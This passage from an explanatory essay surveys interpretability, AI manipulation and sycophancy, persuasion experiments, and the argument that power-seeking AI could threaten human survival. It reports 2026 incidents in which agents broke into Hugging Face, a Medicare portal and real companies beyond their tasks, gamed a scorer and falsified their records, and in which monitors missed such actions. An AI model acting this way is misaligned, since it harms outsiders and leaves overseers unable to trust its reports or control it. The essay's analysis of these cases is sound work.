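Interpretability researchers try to find causes of a model's output that the model's own explanation leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match this computation, saying that it had added the ones and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

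Researchers can check their own explanations by changing something inside the model and seeing what happens. A year earlier, another Anthropic team had found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model began to claim to be the bridge. This is much better evidence that the pattern affects what the model says than the fact that it appears whenever someone mentions the bridge. But the methods often fail. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

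Safety researchers hope to use these methods to find out whether a model has an aim that its developers don't know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams were helped partly by searching the training data, so the study is also a good argument for documentation, at least for auditors.

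Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics researchers study cases where explanations of decisions are missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on, while AI safety researchers look inside models to understand, monitor and control them. A rejected borrower, for example, would have more use for a counterfactual showing what would have changed the decision on her loan than for a diagram of the model's internal activity. That counterfactual would be of little help to someone who wants to know what the model would do if it ran the bank. Both communities use counterfactuals and methods that show which parts of an input mattered, but tracing a model's internal computations is still mostly safety research.

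These methods can also help with fairness. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that adding realistic details about an employer made language models favour Black and female applicants, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, and telling them not to discriminate did not reliably stop it. The researchers then neutralised the models' internal patterns linked to race and gender, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5%. A rejected applicant would still need an explanation of her own case, because a pattern across thousands of applications doesn't show why the model turned her down.

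## Manipulation and persuasion

Suppose a bank rejects a borrower because of her debt and her age, but tells her only about the debt. The explanation is true, but it steers her away from making a complaint. Many people would call this manipulation, but the word is hard to define, partly because people influence one another constantly, mostly in harmless ways.

Suppose a gym wants to stop a member from cancelling. It could use any of these kinds of influence:

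- *Rational persuasion* gives someone reasons to weigh. The gym shows him that he has come twice a week since June.
- *Deception* causes a false belief. The gym tells him, wrongly, that rejoining costs twice as much.
- *Coercion* leaves someone no acceptable alternative. The gym threatens to ruin his credit record.
- A *nudge* changes how choices appear without removing any or making them much more costly. The website puts "pause my membership" above "cancel".
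- *Manipulation* is usually thought to be neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The trainer hints that the whole class will think he is a quitter.

These overlap. Deception is a common way to manipulate people, and philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

### Three definitions and three cases

Three cases help test the main definitions. In the first, a chatbot changes a voter's mind about a tax using only true facts. In the second, a smoker installs a health app to help him quit, and at the time he usually buys cigarettes, it shows him a photo of his daughter. In the third, a user says good night to a companion chatbot (software that plays the role of a friend or partner), and it begs him not to leave it alone.

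Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this view, the chatbot does nothing wrong if the voter knows it is arguing for one side. The same sentences are manipulation if the chatbot's owner has secretly told it to favour the tax, which seems right. The app is harder to judge. The smoker knows what it is for but may not know how it times the photos, and Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the definition has to specify what must be hidden. The companion is the hardest case for the definition, because its plea is completely open. Guilt trips and nagging are also open, yet people commonly count them as manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Defenders of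 the definition can answer that a user who knows the companion is trying to make him feel guilty still makes his own decision, or that the company's interest in longer sessions is hidden from him.

A second definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Under this definition, the chatbot does not manipulate the voter, since he or she can think about the facts. But the photo gives the smoker no new information and works on his feelings, so the app looks manipulative, and so would most graphic warnings about smoking. The companion's user may think carefully about whether to leave, then stay because he feels guilty. If the companion bypasses his reason because it works through emotion, then the photo bypasses the smoker's reason too.

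The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness. This account fits the companion best, because the companion's plea plays on guilt or loneliness. It also explains why a health app could go too far. In Klenk's example, a digital assistant looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. But the account leaves open what counts as a weakness, and a father's love for his daughter hardly seems to be one.

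Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Whatever the definition, it matters that the smoker chose the app's goal, while the companion's user was trying to go to bed.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many definitions also require an intention to manipulate, and perhaps nobody had one. Suppose a company trains its AI companion to lengthen conversations, and the model tries different farewells. Every user leaves after a plain "good night", but one in five stays another ten minutes after a plea, which adds two minutes to the average session. Training makes replies that lengthen conversations more likely, so the model pleads more and more often. No employee wrote the plea or wanted users to feel guilty.

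*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if its behaviour is best understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach its objective. The companion clearly has the incentive, but the plea alone cannot establish intent. Carroll and colleagues add that a system rewarded over a longer period has more opportunity to manipulate, because it can change a user's habits gradually. They also stress that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers.

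Klenk himself argues that influence is manipulative when it is meant to be effective and the method was not chosen in order to show people good reasons. This definition doesn't require an intention to trick or harm anyone. A company that lets software test many web pages and keep whichever sells most can therefore manipulate its customers without knowing what the chosen page looks like. The companion's plea clearly qualifies, and so does the tax chatbot if it picks true facts because they move voters, whether or not those facts matter most. But the definition seems too broad. It also seems to cover someone who dresses up for a job interview to make an impression, since the suit gives the employer little reason to hire him.

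*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intentions to an AI system based on its designers' aims, its users' aims or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects are probably the most useful basis for the companion, because once the company has seen in its own data that pleas keep people online, it can hardly claim that it didn't intend this effect.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. It is the clearest example of training producing manipulation that nobody planned. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to give answers that score well. People tend to like agreement and praise, so the model learns to provide them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had started using thumbs-up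 and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this had probably weakened its safeguards against sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. People also trusted sycophantic models more, which gives developers little commercial reason to fix the problem. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), earlier experiments found that agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also thought they were more intelligent after using the models, and they rated the sycophantic ones as less biased. In tests on medical and mathematical questions, models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases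 after the user disagreed.

Sycophancy fits the hidden-influence definition well, because flattery works best on someone who takes it for an honest opinion. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes calling models "complacent" instead, because a sycophant flatters people to gain something and a language model has no interests to advance. This is a fair warning against reading motives into software. But a woman whose chatbot assures her that she was right to read her husband's messages gets the same bad advice whichever word is used, and the company that runs the chatbot does have an interest in her coming back. Some of the users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) blame a side effect of training, and others blame a deliberate business decision. Developers have tried several remedies, but *Good Arguments Against the People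 Pleasers* (2026) reports that sycophancy still appears in difficult settings.

### Experiments on persuasion

A chatbot can also be used to change someone's mind. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person online. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponents, such as their age, sex and politics, their odds of moving towards its side were over 80% higher than with a human debater. Such an increase would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

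Much larger experiments suggest that personalisation is not the main danger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved nearly 12 points further towards its side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

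Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the researchers trained models on people's attitudes and backgrounds. Other changes mattered more, and most of them made the models less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
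| Training for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 points | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o compared with its older one | +3.5 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |

The most effective training for persuasion used a second model to predict how much each of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind and choose the best one. This improved leading commercial models by only about 0.6 points, but it raised a small free model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the big companies' safeguards.

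The successful methods all packed more factual claims into the conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the researchers estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would make about 22 claims per conversation and get nearly 30% of them wrong. The errors themselves don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims.

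### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

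The debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to a similar length and speed, and its claims per conversation then fell from about 37 to 12. This is better evidence that claims matter than a correlation, although the limit also changed the length and pace of the messages.

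Participants were bad at spotting false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of its information was wrong. This complicates the case of the chatbot that persuades with facts. A voter who gets 37 claims in 15 minutes receives reasons, as rational persuasion requires, but has little chance to weigh them.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve, and the choice of information seems to matter. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that information about an issue was among the best ways to change people's attitudes but the least effective way to get them to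 sign a petition. A model that is good at changing attitudes may therefore be less good at getting people to act.

Most of the effects also faded. Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants, and its follow-up result barely reached statistical significance.

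### Companions and emotional reliance

Companion apps can influence users without winning an argument. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells from users of six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the companion replied with a tactic such as a guilt trip or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments that imitated these tactics, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, designed for well-being, used no such tactics, so a companion can evidently work without them.

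A chatbot can prolong a conversation without making the user dependent on it. The best evidence on dependence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

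De Freitas and colleagues have also found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while, about as much as talking to a person does. Both findings could be true, because a companion could bring temporary relief to a user who would be better off without the habit. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns* describes how this can happen with a chatbot's flattery: "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." The lawsuits against Character.AI allege much worse harm, but they concern few users and can't show how common such harm is.

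### Influence outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot. Critics object that this overstates AI's influence, because few people would have such a conversation otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this objection in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), with a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

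The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. In the secret campaign, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. People who saw the arguments moved only slightly more. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

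This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot's owner could easily change millions of minds with a hidden instruction. But Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained and they didn't train the models for persuasion. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Chatbots can therefore persuade people covertly when they are already talking about the subject.

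The objection is also weaker for sycophancy and AI companions, because the user brings up the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband gives it a chance to influence her decision, and she may ask again every night. An engineer who checks an AI system's work can't avoid its arguments, which is one reason some safety researchers worry that a misaligned system could use persuasion to escape human control.

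## The argument that AI threatens human survival

Talking an engineer round would be one way for a misaligned AI system to escape human control. Whether a system would try, and whether this could end in human extinction, depends on a longer argument. Bostrom made its best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a blunter one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split it into stages and gave each a probability. The argument goes roughly like this:

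1. People will build very capable AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. It is hard to give such systems the goals their makers intend.
3. A system with the wrong goals has reason to seek power and resist correction.
4. People will put some of these systems to use anyway.
5. People will fail to stop them.
6. The result will be permanent, and a disaster for humanity.

This argument covers systems that act against human wishes, so it leaves out misuse. If a terrorist group used AI to make a pathogen, the system would be doing what its user asked. For this reason, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat misuse as a separate route to extinction. Misuse doesn't require a superintelligence or a system with its own goals, and making AI more obedient to its users could increase the danger from misuse. The argument also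 leaves out gradual routes, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI without any system acting against their wishes.

### Building capable agents

Carlsmith's version requires AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. The systems do not have to be superintelligent, but they must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people.

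Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind this premise. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread just as slowly through the economy, however fast the models improve. They call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and argue that people's power over the world comes mainly from technology rather than raw intelligence.

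Carlsmith concedes part of this. Writers on AI risk often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so people should be careful about building something cleverer than themselves. But he points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that AI spreads slowly and that superintelligence makes no sense. In 2021 Carlsmith thought there was a 20% chance that companies would have no strong reason to build planning agents, because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. That doubt has been settled, since companies now sell agents as a main product and the best can finish a week's worth of programming. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI companies use their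 own systems first, and a dangerous one could do a lot of damage before most businesses had heard of it.

### Wrong goals and the search for power

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses its goals directly. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweet drinks. A system trained to please its users might similarly end up pursuing something that was only correlated with pleasing them during training.

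In an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says she doesn't think a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from holding it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing but would not change its goal to winning.

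A better objection is that current models mostly do what people ask, so training may be good enough. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to use, partly because developers could train hard against any power-seeking they observed. But developers can only penalise what they notice. In the training run that Google described in October 2026, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Its reasoning contained fewer mentions of shortcuts, but its solutions showed more signs of them.

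The next premise rests on what Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*. Some things are useful for almost any goal, including staying in operation, having money and computing power, and keeping one's goals unchanged. An agent told to keep a company profitable for ten years can't do so if someone switches it off in the second year. It would have a reason to prevent this even if it had no fear of death and no dislike of people. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear technology, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

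But an agent that has a reason to seek power may still not do it. An agent booking a flight has nothing to gain from taking over the airline, since buying the ticket is quicker and safer. Power-seeking is much more plausible in agents with large, long-lasting goals, and a model trained on short tasks may not have any. This is less reassuring if companies ask for agents that pursue longer-term goals, and they have a reason to, because an agent that can run a department for a year is worth far more to them than one that can book a flight.

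### The chances to intervene

Even if dangerous systems are possible, companies have good reasons not to release them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where developers with poor safety records fell behind more careful competitors. Carlsmith agrees that companies will want to avoid disasters, but he doubts this is enough. If people want tables and the only ones anyone can make are flammable, he argues, companies will have an incentive to make them. He expects the least careful developers to go first and put pressure on the rest. A developer whose product harms everyone also suffers only a small part of that harm.

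Many critics think people would stop a dangerous system well before it could kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

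Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these chances would come too late. A superintelligence could copy itself to many places, earn money on financial markets, break into the systems it needed and persuade people to help it. It would also expect attempts to switch it off and prepare for them. Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the decision about whether to build such a system. But developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back, and none of the leading companies joined the six-month pause that thousands of people called for in 2023.

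This reply works well if the system is better than people at everything, but partly because it assumes the system would succeed at whatever it tried. Richards's argument is much stronger if the system is brilliant at programming but bad at running a power station. The 2023 refusal also came before any serious incident. Carlsmith expects frightening failures to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and notes that nuclear accidents made some countries build fewer reactors. He thinks people may well contain a series of worsening failures. People could still lose if AI improved too quickly for them to learn from each failure, if safe systems performed worse than unsafe ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they were strong enough to win.

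Yudkowsky and Soares are far less hopeful about learning from failure. Engineers can test a space probe on the ground for years, but they can't replace a broken part after launch. Similarly, developers can practise on weak AI systems, but their methods have to work the first time they are used on a system that could kill them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can control AI agents without giving them perfect goals. They recommend limiting what an agent can access, monitoring what it does, and building in ways to shut it down, as engineers already do with other unreliable machinery. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also want governments to invest in *resilience*, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, rather than restrict which models companies may release. The AI Futures Project denies that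 control is enough without alignment. Much of this disagreement is about who will do the monitoring. People can closely monitor a few agents, but monitoring a million requires other AI systems, and someone has to know that those systems are trustworthy.

### Human failings

Another objection is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, greedy, malicious or too ready to believe the hype. On this view, if society dealt with those failings, as it has good reason to do anyway, it would have little need to study the risk of machines taking over.

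Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better. But they argue that the objection becomes trivial if every bad decision about AI counts as a human failing, because every accident with any technology could then be blamed on people. Telling people to be less careless is also poor advice unless they know what to be careful about. An engineer who has never considered that an agent might tamper with its own records has no reason to protect them. Some of the remedies do involve changing how people behave, but AI can still be dangerous even if harm requires both a careless company and a misaligned system.

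The last premise gets the least argument. Extinction is permanent by definition. People who had only lost power might hope to regain it, but an AI system that had taken it would have reason to stop them. Someone could also argue that rule by AI would turn out well. Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of 95%. He accepts that people may one day be right to share power with AI systems, but he objects to having this forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

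### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, the evidence for most of these premises came from thought experiments and small laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

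The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer they got by cheating, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating, so the cheating would have worked without any break-in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others developed ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, all of which were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated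 to deceive humans.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators relied on AI to read most of the records, and they did not look into whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July the company had said that the models seemed to mistake real targets for part of the exercise, but it now thinks this explanation relied too heavily on what the models had written. One model recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise included it, and attacked. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that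 it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the case with clearer signs that the systems were real, it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment.

The incidents are good evidence for the first two premises. Capable agents that make long plans exist, and their developers had not managed to give them the goals they intended. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that one cause of break-ins is cheating learned in training. Anthropic built a simple simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tried it on eight of its ordinary models, none of which attacked. A model that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The results from the ordinary models suggest that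 developers can do something about the problem.

A critic quoted by Common Dreams complained that talk of "rogue" AI mistakes a faulty reward function, on a task that people had assigned, for autonomy. The critic is probably right about what happened in July, but this does little to weaken the argument, because a faulty reward is one of the main ways a system could get the wrong goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead stresses that models continued after their own reasoning had identified a problem.

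The evidence on power-seeking is weaker. OpenAI's agents collected passwords, access and helpers because these helped them pass a test, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But neither investigation found agents that sought power beyond what the task seemed to need, or that tried to survive after it ended.

The July attack also provides little evidence about whether companies would release a dangerous system, because the main model involved was an internal prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The incident does show that a system can attack outsiders before anyone releases it, so careful release decisions are not enough.

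The evidence is mixed on whether people would stop such systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because it believed the model's claims about a simulation. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when researchers hid the model's written reasoning. However, Hugging Face cut off the agents within days, and Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour in tests. Newer Claude models also took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated replays, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Neither case is evidence of whether a loss of control could become permanent.

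*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) draws a darker conclusion. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is a judgement about severity, not a probability. She fears that agents will set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the monitoring, while the company hands more of its work to those models and governments and armies come to depend on them. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The July agents made little effort to hide from people. She worries that later ones will, and that there may then be no second warning as clear as this one.

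### Multiplying the stages

Carlsmith's stages differ slightly from the six premises above. He splits the building of capable agents into two stages, whether it is possible and whether anyone has reason to do it, and he combines wrong goals and power-seeking into one. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier stages have come true, so he can multiply them.

| Stage, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
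|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
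| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changes to the first two rows could account for much of an increase like that. Someone who was sure that companies would build such agents could raise both figures to 100%, leave the others alone, and get about 10%.

Yudkowsky calls one objection to this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People rarely give any single step a very high probability, so an argument cut into enough steps will always look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards must have failed, which should make the next failure seem more likely. The disaster could also happen in a way that skips a step. Carlsmith accepts this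 last point and treats his result as a lower bound for disasters caused by power-seeking AI.

The method can also mislead in the other direction, because a detailed story is easy to imagine and so can seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith calls his own argument "a very specific way things could go" and suspects that most such predictions are wrong. He also worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the risk, and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried. Using fewer stages isn't necessarily better, because one big step can hide several conditions that all have to hold. When he redid the calculation with three stages, he again got about 5%, but by then he was used to that answer.

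Small disagreements about each probability can also produce large differences in the result. Someone slightly more worried than Carlsmith might choose 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%, which multiply to about 20%. Someone slightly less worried might choose 50%, 70%, 25%, 50%, 25% and 90%, and get 1%. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

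### How far the estimates differ

Other people's estimates differ even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months debating existential risks. The two groups' estimates were nearly as far apart at the end as at the start. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave his estimate in a 2024 radio interview, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published his in 2023.

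| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5% (median) |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | AI causes extinction within 30 years | 10% to 20% |
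| Christiano, 2023 | AI takes over | 22% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods | Near certainty |

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, would put the risk lower than any of these. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover but 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence, while the tournament's forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would. But wording can't explain all of the spread. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers specifically about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control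 AI, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the same outcome from any AI-related cause. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes together, so many of these answers must be rough guesses.

The lowest figures may also be out of date. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve has probably also underestimated the chance of dangerous systems, though not necessarily the chance that people will fail to control them.

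All the numbers in the table predate the break-ins of 2026. Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should stop producing such numbers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes their view that estimating the probability of this kind of risk "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calculate it from. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but humanity has never lost control to a machine. Carlsmith answers that numbers expose disagreements that vague words hide. If two people call the risk "significant", one may mean 1% and the other 40%. A government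 that decides how much to spend on preventing it is also assuming some probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. That is a good reason to ask people for their numbers, but averaging them would not produce a measurement, and a law that depended on the difference between 5% and 10% would require precision that nobody has.

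## What separates the two framings

People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 20% can both work within the existential-risk framing, so the probability someone assigns doesn't separate it from the trustworthy-AI framing. People usually draw the line in one of six ways: present versus future harm, certain versus speculative harm, small versus extreme harm, harm to some groups versus harm to everyone, bad institutions versus bad machine goals, or justice versus control. All six have counterexamples, and two events in 2026 don't fit neatly into most of them.

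### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending without the safeguards that its public models usually have. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of past runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

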